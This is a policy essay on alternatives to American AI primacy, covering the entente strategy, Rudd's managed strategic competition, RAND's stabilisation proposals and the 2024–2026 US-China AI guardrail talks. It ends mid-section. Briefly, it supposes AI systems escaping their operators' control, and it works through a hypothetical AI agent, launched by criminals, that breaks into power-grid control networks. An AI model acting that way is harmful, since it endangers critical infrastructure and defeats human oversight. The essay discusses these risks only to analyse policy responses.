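# Managed competition and accommodation as alternatives to American AI primacy

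## American AI primacy and the alternatives to it

American AI primacy is the aim of keeping the United States clearly ahead of every rival in advanced artificial intelligence and using that lead to shape world order. In practice the rival is China, the only other country with well-funded laboratories working near the frontier. The aim has support in both parties. President Trump made it official policy in 2025, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere else too. Critics include scholars who want a more modest American foreign policy, former officials, economists, law professors, and executives who want to sell more chips. They all object to some part of how Washington now competes but agree on little else. Between them they have proposed several ways for the two countries to live with each other's AI.

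### The official aim

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with the claim that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Trump's preamble, quoted in Computer Weekly, set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan argues that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. Its measures fall under three headings: lighter regulation, a rapid build-up of data centres and electricity supply, and diplomacy that spreads American AI abroad while keeping the best hardware from adversaries.

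That last heading contains two conflicting ideas of winning. One is to stay ahead by denying China what it needs, and the other is to sell as widely as possible. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Janet Egan observed that the Biden administration had relied mainly on restriction and that Trump had shifted the emphasis to promotion. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", a remark quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Egan's colleague Vivek Chilukuri warned that governments already nervous about depending on American cloud companies may not like hearing that Washington seeks dominance.

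### Chips, compute and open-weight models

The "stack" in Sacks's phrase is the set of layers that AI needs, from chips and data centres up to models and applications. AI chips are processors that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers use many of them to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its answers improve, and then need more to run the finished model for customers. This processing power is called compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, ranks compute as the most important ingredient of frontier AI.

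Export controls forbid companies to sell certain goods to certain countries without a government licence. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It can do this because American firms such as Nvidia design the leading chips, but it depends on the cooperation of companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands that carry out essential manufacturing steps. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Some people who worry about AI catastrophe also favour compute governance, which means regulating AI by controlling or monitoring its hardware, because so few firms make these chips and inspectors can count them.

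Models themselves are harder to contain. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. Chinese laboratories have released many of their strong models this way, although Anthropic reported in May 2026 that they had begun to keep their best ones private. A competitor can also learn from a closed model by distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, two American law professors, write that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies.

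### The entente strategy

The fullest argument for primacy comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed what he called an entente strategy, an idea he credited to a draft from the research organisation RAND. As Transformer summarises it, a coalition of allied countries would build powerful AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian governments could then either move towards liberal democracy and share the economic benefits, or face a militarily superior coalition. Amodei hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

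In a June 2026 essay, Amodei restated the plan in more detail. Members of the coalition would share chips and chip-making equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI, and renounce AI-powered repression at home. Like-minded democracies would join first, and other states could follow once they met the coalition's standards, ideally until every country belonged. The terms look softer than those of 2024 because each member keeps full authority over its own affairs, but a government that wants to keep using AI to repress its people still could not join.

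The proposal responds to two fears. The first is about war. Amodei compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The usual reply is that nuclear weapons protect even a much weaker state. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei answers that powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. He admits that this may prove impossible but considers the stakes too high to assume so. The second fear is about life inside autocracies. Dictators have always depended on people who sometimes refuse to carry out orders, and AI enforcers would remove that limit on their power.

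Much of this rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs the argument from its proponents' writings. In this argument, once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then applies these systems to weapons, cyberattack and missile defence until it can disarm an opponent easily and with little risk, after which nobody can catch up. The argument assumes that the leader can keep control of its own AI, which many people worried about AI catastrophe deny.

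Some who accept the argument do not want to use such an advantage to attack. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that once an American victory was clearly coming, Washington should offer China non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the spread of the technology and common safety norms. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want to bargain from a winning position, whereas most of the alternatives to primacy require a bargain, or at least an understanding, before anyone has won.

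The case for an American lead can also be made without claiming that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. Anthropic rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, but calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that a close contest would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments afraid to regulate. It also expects safety talks with China to go better if America is well ahead.

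Critics doubt that such a lead would last. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point to OpenAI's o1, its first model to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about how o1 worked, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, because o1's existence had shown that the approach was effective. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap in spring 2026 at two to three months. Anthropic's estimate that spring was "at least several months".

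These figures count against the idea that America already has a commanding lead. They are weaker evidence against Amodei's decisive-advantage argument, which concerns what happens once AI does the research. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns at that point, with hardware and electricity as the lasting bottlenecks, while Anthropic expects more compute to allow more experiments and so widen the gap. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its argument but does not refute it. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence.

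### Restraint, defensive realism and accommodation

A grand strategy is a state's theory of how best to make itself secure. Since the Cold War ended, American governments have mostly moved between primacy, which relies on military strength and a willingness to act alone, and a more cooperative approach that works through international institutions. A third school, restraint, has long been marginal. Its supporters argue that the United States is already very safe because of its favourable position and its nuclear deterrent. They want fewer military commitments abroad, fewer alliances that could drag the country into war, and more reliance on diplomacy and trade.

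The case for restraint usually rests on defensive realism. Realists hold that states compete because no authority stands above them to guarantee their safety. Defensive realists add that a state is normally safest when it has enough power to protect itself and stops there, since seeking more alarms its neighbours and leads them to arm. Offensive realists think a prudent state takes as much power as it can get. Defensive realists worry about the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look to the other like preparations for attack. Arbel and Tokson, who are not restrainers, think talk of an AI race has this effect.

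Accommodation is a narrower idea. It means making concessions to a rival's interests or status to reduce conflict with it. A country can practise restraint without accommodating anyone, by bringing troops home and conceding nothing, and it can accommodate a rival while remaining heavily armed. Washington would be accommodating Beijing if, to improve relations, it stopped pressing a third country to remove Chinese AI systems. Selling chips to China because Nvidia wanted the revenue would be trade rather than accommodation, since the aim would not be to reduce conflict.

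### Five proposals

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligent AI, describes the US as choosing between a US-led project and a system of international control that includes China. The proposals below mostly fall between those options and would change the terms of the rivalry without ending it.

| Proposal | What Washington would do | What Beijing would do | Fit with the other proposals |
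|---|---|---|---|
| Managed competition | Keep competing, but settle red lines with Beijing and keep channels open in a crisis | Observe the same red lines and answer when Washington calls | Needs guardrails to give it content; can coexist with strict chip controls |
| Mutual guardrails | Accept limits on some military uses of AI and report serious incidents | Accept the same limits and report its own incidents | Compatible with all the others |
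| Rough parity | Tolerate Chinese gains that do not threaten America's basic security | Give up any bid for a decisive lead of its own | Weakens the main reason for strict chip controls; easier to sustain with guardrails |
| Technology spheres | Tolerate a group of countries that rely on Chinese AI | Tolerate a group that relies on American AI | Needs rough parity; conflicts with any plan to keep China itself on American chips |
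| Looser chip controls | License more sales of advanced chips to China | Allow its companies to buy them | Helps to bring about rough parity; fits badly with separate spheres |

The guardrails row leaves out a dispute. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and sees no conflict between them and an American lead. Others think that pursuing dominance undermines the talks before they start. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. That is one person's remark, but it illustrates the disagreement over whether a rival bargains more readily when it is losing or when it feels secure.

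A different objection to parity and spheres of influence is Amodei's warning that even a stable balance could leave the world divided into autocratic blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each power unable to conquer the others but free to crush its own population. An advocate of restraint can reply that the United States has never been able to guarantee liberty inside China. The reply has some force, but an advocate who makes it concedes that the arrangement offers only peace between the powers.

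### Who counts as a restraint critic

The proposals come from different authors and schools of thought. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, calls his proposal managed strategic competition, and it assumes that the United States and China will both keep trying to win. Arbel and Tokson support guardrails, namely cooperation on safety standards and international agreements on military AI, but they still consider American leadership in AI worth having. The idea of technology spheres applies an old realist argument about territory to chips and software. The argument is that great powers do better to tolerate each other's zones of influence than to fight over them.

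Among the alternatives, looser chip controls have the least to do with restraint. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips so that China would have less reason to develop its own. Both are arguments for primacy through market share. Amodei firmly rejects them, likening such sales to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. A restrainer may favour the same sales because a more capable China does not seem especially alarming, rather than to preserve primacy.

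A fair test of whether a writer supports an alternative to American AI primacy is whether they would accept a China roughly equal in AI so long as the United States remained secure. Few writers have said in print that they would. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies note that much of the literature on restraint has not made the connection to AI. That literature grew out of arguments about wars and bases, and contains little about economic policy or private companies, where most decisions about AI are made. Much of the programme for managed competition and accommodation therefore comes from former officials, business figures and economists who accept only parts of it.

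Lonergan and Jensen criticise the AI race because they hold that a gap between rivals matters only if it grows large enough to endanger American security. They still think the United States should strive to lead the world in AI, and they favour permissive regulation at home so that its technology companies can grow. Abiri objects to the race because governments use it as an excuse to dismantle safety rules, so critics of the race can disagree about how Congress should regulate AI.

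## Managed strategic competition

Kevin Rudd's proposal would leave the rivalry between the United States and China in place but give it rules. In *Short of War*, a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Rudd argued that the two governments should accept a few hard limits on what their armed forces and security services do, compete openly over almost everything else, and cooperate on problems that hurt both. This is the mildest of the alternatives to AI primacy. Rudd wrote before the release of ChatGPT and mentioned AI only in passing, so his scheme needs some adapting to apply to AI.

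### Limits, competition and a private channel

Most of the limits concern places where the two militaries already operate close to each other. Washington would stop sending senior officials to Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, and would keep strictly to its "one China" policy, under which it recognises only the government in Beijing. Beijing would cut back its military exercises around the island. In the South China Sea, Beijing would build no more artificial islands and would let ships and aircraft pass freely, after which the United States and its allies could reduce their own operations there. Neither country would launch cyberattacks on the other's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid.

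Outside those limits, each government may pursue any advantage it can find in trade, investment, technology and ideology. *China and the U.S.*, an excerpt from Rudd's book *The Avoidable War* (2022), gives semiconductors as an example. In *The Impact of US-China Relations*, a speech at Glasgow University, Rudd (2024) called this part of the scheme "no-holds-barred, but non-violent" competition. The areas he reserves for cooperation include climate change, pandemics, financial stability, nuclear arms control and military AI. In *Managed Strategic Competition*, an address to a forum of China's foreign ministry, Rudd (2021) listed "limitations on AI warfare" alongside nuclear arms control.

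To keep these areas apart, Rudd wants each president to put one senior official in charge of the whole relationship. The American would be the national security adviser. China might send the head of the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands its armed forces, or both. They would negotiate the limits in confidence and call each other when either side appeared to have broken one. The talks would be confidential because a leader can accept a limit in private that would look like surrender in public. Because the officials would handle both tariffs and Taiwan, one could assure the other that a new tariff was not meant as a signal about Taiwan.

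Rudd relies on deterrence to prevent a deliberate war, which requires Beijing to believe that it would lose too much by attacking Taiwan. The limits and the private channel are meant to prevent a war that neither government wants. Such a war might begin if one side misread an ambiguous act as a threat and responded in a way that gave the other real grounds for alarm. With agreed limits, both sides know beforehand which acts would bring escalation, and they must talk through the channel before going further.

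In 2021 Rudd thought managed strategic competition would need Ronald Reagan's rule of "trust but verify" to win over sceptics in Washington. By 2022 he had dropped the call for trust and relied on verification alone, which each country would carry out with its existing intelligence systems. If either side broke the rules, the other would no longer be bound by them. The arrangement therefore lasts only while both governments prefer it to competition without rules, and Rudd admits that it could not stop a planned surprise attack.

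### Sorting AI into the framework

Red lines suit acts that could start a war if the other side misread them. Obvious candidates are an AI-run attack on a power grid and handing command of nuclear weapons to AI. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping have already agreed not to do the latter. Open competition would cover nearly everything AI companies do, from hiring researchers and building data centres to selling models in third countries. The two governments might share what they learn about AI accidents and systems that escape their operators' control, because such a system could harm both countries.

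The same AI model can write software for a paying customer and search a foreign network for weaknesses, and no government will give up a model that its companies sell. A red line therefore has to prohibit particular uses of a model, and each side has to detect violations after they happen.

Chip controls are a harder problem. Under Rudd's rules they are ordinary competition, so Washington could keep them, but Beijing does not accept this. Rudd observed in Glasgow that Washington describes its controls as a "small yard with high fences", meaning strict limits on a few technologies, while China objects to any yard at all. The two governments cannot agree on which rules apply to AI until they settle their biggest dispute about it, which is whether the controls are competition or an attempt to cripple China's economy.

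### An intrusion that neither government ordered

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, breaks into the control network of an electricity company in Ohio. Investigators find that it runs on a Chinese open-weight model and receives instructions from a server in Shenzhen. In the same week, engineers in Guangdong find a similar agent in their own grid, running on an American model. A criminal gang launched both, hoping for a ransom, but neither government knows that.

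Without a framework, American officials look at the model, the server and the target and conclude that China's military is preparing to cut the power during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese officials conclude the same about the American military. Each government orders its hackers deeper into the other's grid so that it can make the same threat in return. These intrusions are real, and when defenders discover them, they seem to confirm the original conclusion. By then, a phone call between the two governments may not help. *Kevin Rudd's The Avoidable War* (Thornton, Medcalf and colleagues, 2022), a set of reviews with a response from Rudd, recalls that Beijing suspended military dialogue in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

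Under the framework, both governments have already agreed that an attack on a power grid crosses a red line, and the national security adviser must call Beijing before anyone retaliates. Rudd doesn't describe what happens after that call, but each side could deny responsibility without having to believe the other's denial. Washington could ask Beijing to seize the server in Shenzhen, Beijing could ask Washington to make the American company close the gang's accounts, and both could ask for technical records. If the intrusions then stop in both countries, the criminal explanation becomes more likely. If they continue from a Chinese military network, Washington has better evidence and can retaliate with more confidence.

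The example also exposes weaknesses. An agent can do its damage in minutes, so the call can limit the retaliation but not the attack. Rudd's limit covers attacks on infrastructure but not espionage, yet an agent that is only mapping a network may look just like one preparing to shut it down. Verification is also harder than it is for missile silos, which satellites can count, because a government may not even know whether one of its own contractors launched a piece of software.

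Beijing may also not want crisis hotlines to work. Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025) write in *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, a RAND study, that China's military has shown little interest in crisis procedures and appears to see them as a threat to its ability to exploit a crisis. They add that Beijing has recently shown some signs of recognising dangers such as unsafe interceptions of American ships and aircraft.

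### RAND's proposals and their withdrawal

The RAND study is the fullest attempt to write rules of this kind for technology. Mazarr and colleagues paired American and Chinese scholars to examine Taiwan, the South China Sea, and science and technology, and drew up recommendations for each. They found stability hard to define in technology, where competitors are always trying to displace one another, and settled on defining it as competition without extreme efforts to cripple the other side. One of their examples of a dangerous policy is seeking a decisive technological advantage with the stated purpose of gaining coercive control over the rival. Beijing could easily see Amodei's entente strategy as such a policy, since his coalition would offer terms from a position of military superiority.

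In the near term, they propose that each government warn that interference with its laboratories, data centres or chip factories would bring an immediate and proportional response, and that stealing the weights of its AI models would bring a significant one. Each would also promise to limit its use of AI-enabled cyber capabilities in peacetime, and the two would turn the understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear command into a formal agreement. Once relations had improved, the two governments could study how AI systems might escape human control and set up a Joint Warning Center, staffed partly by experts from third countries, to watch for dangerous AI events and prepare responses.

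Mazarr and colleagues also note that Beijing tends to tie issues together, whereas the Soviet Union would negotiate over nuclear arms while it fought proxy wars in Africa. China cancelled climate talks in retaliation for Pelosi's visit and demanded relief from export controls in return for a deeper dialogue on AI safety. Rudd's scheme depends on keeping security, competition and cooperation apart, so it will not work well with a government that trades one against another. Still, the Obama administration did obtain a limited and temporary change in China's behaviour in cyberspace in 2015.

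RAND released *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* in October 2025 and soon took it down. On the study's page, RAND gives "further review" as the only reason. RAND explains in a general notice, *Publication Withdrawn*, that it withdraws publications "in exceedingly rare cases", to uphold its research standards or for other reasons. A commentator in The Wire, an Indian news outlet, blamed an American outcry over the study's passages on Taiwan, but RAND has not confirmed this.

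Some readers online took the study as a sign of a fundamental change in American thinking. The Japan Times (2025) disagreed, and the text supports the newspaper's reading. The study looked for limited ways to steady a hostile relationship and treated anything larger as implausible for now. The withdrawal does not refute its arguments, but it means that nobody can cite the proposals as RAND's settled view.

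### The Quincy Institute's economic and scientific version

Rudd leaves trade and technology to open competition. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, proposes a strategy for Asia with similar red lines and bounded areas of competition, but it wants to rebuild economic and technological ties and make them as closely integrated as possible.

Jake Werner, who directs the institute's East Asia programme, made the economic case in May 2026 in *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship*. He argues that shutting out Chinese companies deprives American ones of sales, competitive pressure and exposure to know-how in industries such as batteries and robotics, where China is taking the lead. He would welcome Chinese investment in advanced industries on conditions. His model is a proposed European law under which a Chinese investment of more than €100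 million would have to meet four of six requirements, covering matters such as joint ventures, technology transfer and local jobs. China once imposed similar terms on foreign companies. He would also have Washington add security safeguards and monitor whether Chinese investors kept their promises.

Oren Cass, an opponent of Chinese investment whom Werner quotes, fears that subsidised Chinese firms would drive American rivals out of business and then withdraw production, leaving the country with no industry. Werner calls this catastrophising and attributes it to a loss of confidence in American vitality, which does not answer the argument. His conditions on Chinese investment are a better reply, though they work only if Washington enforces them. If a company shares its technology with a local partner and later withdraws, the partner still has the technology.

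Werner also expects his plan to promote peace. He argues that advocates of confrontation in both countries exploit economic resentment, and that a profitable relationship would weaken them. That is plausible, though he offers no evidence that investment would have this effect. He also does not discuss AI models or chips, so his plan would reopen the wider economic relationship without a policy for AI itself.

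The institute's scientific proposal comes from Simon and Wagner (2025), whose *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* reports that the number of papers with both American and Chinese authors fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022. American collaboration with the European Union grew by 21 per cent between 2017 and 2024, so Americans had not lost interest in foreign collaboration as a whole. Almost 30 per cent of the world's scientific papers now have a Chinese author, nearly twice the American share. Simon and Wagner conclude that if the United States cuts ties, it will lose sight of the most advanced research. They propose "smart openness", which would build on the two countries' 1979 science agreement. The version renewed in December 2024 requires reciprocity, closer tracking of data and a binding way to resolve disputes.

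Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, turn the idea into a traffic-light system for rating fields of research. Reviewers would ask what kind of harm a field could do, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. A field is green if all three risks are low, yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two or more are high or if the consequences alone would be catastrophic. Seismology and pure mathematics are green. The red list largely follows the government's existing lists of critical technologies, which include AI.

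Smart openness would therefore do little for AI. Under a strict reading, it could even prevent the joint research on loss of control that Mazarr and colleagues recommend, because red-tier research is classified or confined to Americans. The yellow tier is also unclear, since Wagner and Simon reserve it for allies at one point but elsewhere urge American scientists to seek out Chinese partners in fields where China leads. They offer the scheme as a starting point for scientific societies to revise, and those societies would have to settle how it treats AI safety.

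### What it demands of Washington and Beijing

Washington could keep its alliances, its military strength and, in Rudd's version, its chip controls. It would have to stop high-level visits to Taipei and keep its hackers, human or AI, from attacking Chinese infrastructure. Mazarr and colleagues would also have it renounce absolute victory and accept the legitimacy of Communist Party rule. An administration whose official goal is dominance would find that difficult to say and harder to make credible. Werner would also change the rules on Chinese investment.

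Beijing would have to reduce its exercises around Taiwan, stop expanding its artificial islands, and appoint someone who could answer crisis calls and speak for Xi. It would also have to keep talking about AI risks while American chip controls remained in force. Beijing would seem to concede more than Washington, because it would accept military limits near its own coast and get no relief from the chip controls. Rudd acknowledged in 2024 that China had not formally accepted the framework and preferred a formula of its own. He thought the two governments had nevertheless practised something close to managed competition since Biden and Xi met in San Francisco in late 2023.

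### The objection that it settles nothing

Many critics think managed competition expresses a shared wish for calm but leaves every dispute unresolved. China-US Focus' *Short of Disaster* (2021) criticized Rudd for defining success in "shockingly modest terms", under which almost anything short of war would count. The 2022 reviewers liked the aim but doubted anyone would carry it out. Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat, wrote that "to have managed strategic competition, you need to have managers", and saw none in either capital. She argued that Congress had taken over China policy and that a new president could cancel whatever the last one had agreed to. Carla Freeman of the United States Institute of Peace asked why Xi would sign an agreement that constrained him if he believed time was on China's side.

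Rudd concedes much of this. He told the reviewers that if Xi has no interest in a framework, "then we are all in trouble". But he thinks Xi has reasons to put off a war, including a troubled economy and the strength of the American military. He also accepts that his plan would only delay a conflict. In a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, he sees "nothing wrong, let alone cowardly, with kicking this particular can" a long way down the road. Delay gives diplomats time to work, and if governments keep postponing a war, it may never happen.

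Rudd says what each side should give up on Taiwan and the South China Sea, and what it would get in return. He proposes no such exchange for AI, where the criticism that his proposal is vague is fairer. Mazarr and colleagues supply some of the missing terms, but on the central dispute they suggest only that both countries limit technology restrictions to "the most essential domains", which the US government believes it already does.

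If Washington and Beijing put off a confrontation over Taiwan for ten years, the island's status may be much the same, but ten years of open competition in AI would change both countries' positions. If Amodei is right that a lead in AI could become decisive, managed competition might keep the peace only until one side had won and no longer needed the rules. Rudd's case for buying time is as good for AI as for Taiwan if Arbel and Tokson are right that no lead will last.

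## Mutual guardrails on military AI and AI incidents

A guardrail is a limit or a communication procedure that both rivals keep while they compete. Rudd's framework has few terms for AI, and guardrails would supply them. They also have a diplomatic record, unlike rough parity or separate spheres of technology. Since November 2023, American and Chinese officials have announced a statement on nuclear weapons, a government dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. American officials have described further agreements that Chinese accounts leave out, and these are weaker than commitments that both governments have described.

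### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The talks grew out of Biden's meeting with Xi near San Francisco in November 2023. The White House announced that the two governments would meet to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". The Chinese statement was vaguer, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed. It listed AI among several subjects, including counter-narcotics, on which the two countries should cooperate through new or existing channels.

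American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, mainly to discuss military uses of AI, but made no joint commitment. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

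The one clear commitment of the Biden years came that November, at Biden's last meeting with Xi as president, when both leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Biden's national security adviser presented the meeting as part of an effort to keep competition from turning into conflict. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that the nuclear statement was a mutual declaration, not a formal agreement. They write that each government already thought the policy wise and that the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

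The statement is also limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not apply to conventional weapons, and it leaves both countries free to let AI track submarines, interpret radar warnings or recommend a response to the officer who decides. The two countries held no further AI dialogue until September 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described those talks in advance as the first under Trump.

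### Three summits in 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of the talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that its new model, Claude Mythos, had discovered previously unknown software flaws and would not be released to the public. Anthropic instead set up a project to help selected organisations strengthen their defences. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, that Beijing at first suspected American hype, then began to worry that such models would leave Chinese networks exposed. This sequence gives some support to Anthropic's claim that talks go better when America is ahead. But Washington, which had the lead, also became more willing to talk in the same weeks.

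Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, Guo speaks of promoting AI's development and improving its governance but mentions neither a protocol nor non-state actors. Beijing thus confirmed the talks but not Bessent's account of their purpose. Geopolitechs noted in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* that the White House had not yet made a formal announcement.

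On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately respond. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of that week's trade consultations.

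Xi arrived in Washington three days later, and the two presidents contradicted each other in public. Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed, and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

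By 26 September both governments had nevertheless announced the incident channel. The Chinese text, given in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), commits the two sides to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters the presidents had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. His remark comes closer to what Bessent had described in May.

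The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese officials do not seem to have adopted the term, and their list uses "AI" throughout. In May, the White House had also claimed agreement that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its own, but Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Four months later, the Chinese list did say that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. When a Chinese text omits an American claim, Beijing may reject the claim or may not have approved the wording yet.

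The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that at least "minimum guardrails" would be good and that he and Xi had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

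Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) supports only the general point. In it, Xi asks both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The article doesn't mention minimum guardrails or military decisions, although it covers online fraud, illegal immigration and Taiwan. Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include weapons, so the omission does not show that Bessent was wrong, but the claim of a military agreement still depends on his account.

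### Parallel restraint and reciprocal limits

A government may hold back because doing so benefits it whatever its rival does. Suppose a Chinese general proposes letting software launch the country's nuclear missiles as soon as it detects an attack. If the software mistakes sunlight on clouds for incoming missiles, China starts a nuclear war and suffers the retaliation, however the United States controls its own missiles. Beijing can therefore reject the proposal without first inspecting an American command post. If Washington rejects a similar proposal for similar reasons, the result is parallel restraint. MacCarthy and Schonander take the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and offer the nuclear statement as the model for future understandings.

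Armed drones that pick their own targets are a different case, because each country would do worst by giving them up alone. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but these drones can carry on without it. If China gave them up and the United States kept them, heavy jamming would make China's remaining drones useless while American ones went on attacking. Each country might prefer that neither had them. But a reciprocal limit benefits a country only if the other side complies, so each government wants evidence that the other is complying.

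How much evidence each side needs that the other is complying depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If each would willingly give up a weapon as long as the other did, then visits, shared doctrine and a record of good behaviour might be enough. If each could win a war by secretly keeping the weapon while the other gave it up, they need a reliable way to detect cheating and a penalty severe enough to deter it. Autonomous weapons probably belong with the harder cases, because a hidden ability to fight without radio links would be most useful in the first hours of a war.

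American specialists disagree about what arrangement to seek. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. The analyst Paul Triolo expects less than arms control but wants the two governments to define red lines for cyber operations, biological risks, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models and their use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals go too far for now. They want technical officials to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, without trading concessions. Red lines could follow once the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

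MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July 2026 that the two sides should not aim even for shared norms. Their caution was sensible after Geneva, but by November, if Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi had agreed on a norm for military decisions. Neither government has accepted any commitment that would require inspection, which fits MacCarthy and Schonander's view of what is possible.

Parallel restraint can be useful even if governments promise only what they would have done anyway. If American planners wrongly believe that China has automated its nuclear forces, they may feel pressure to speed up their own, and a Chinese statement that it has not done so can ease that pressure. The statement is fairly credible, even without inspections, because China would harm itself by ignoring it.

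The larger weakness is that a government's own reasons for keeping humans in nuclear decisions can change. If Chinese leaders came to fear that an American strike could destroy their missiles and kill the people authorised to launch them, they might think an automatic launch system safer than one that relies on humans. A country that pursued the submarine-hunting and satellite-blinding AI that Amodei imagines would give its rival a reason to take humans out of those decisions. The critics of primacy have a strong argument here, because seeking a decisive strategic advantage could undo the guardrail that is easiest to keep.

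### Four guardrails and the signs of a breach

The proposals discussed since 2024 fall into four groups. They differ in how much a government gains by complying if its rival does not, and in what the rival could observe if that government stopped complying.

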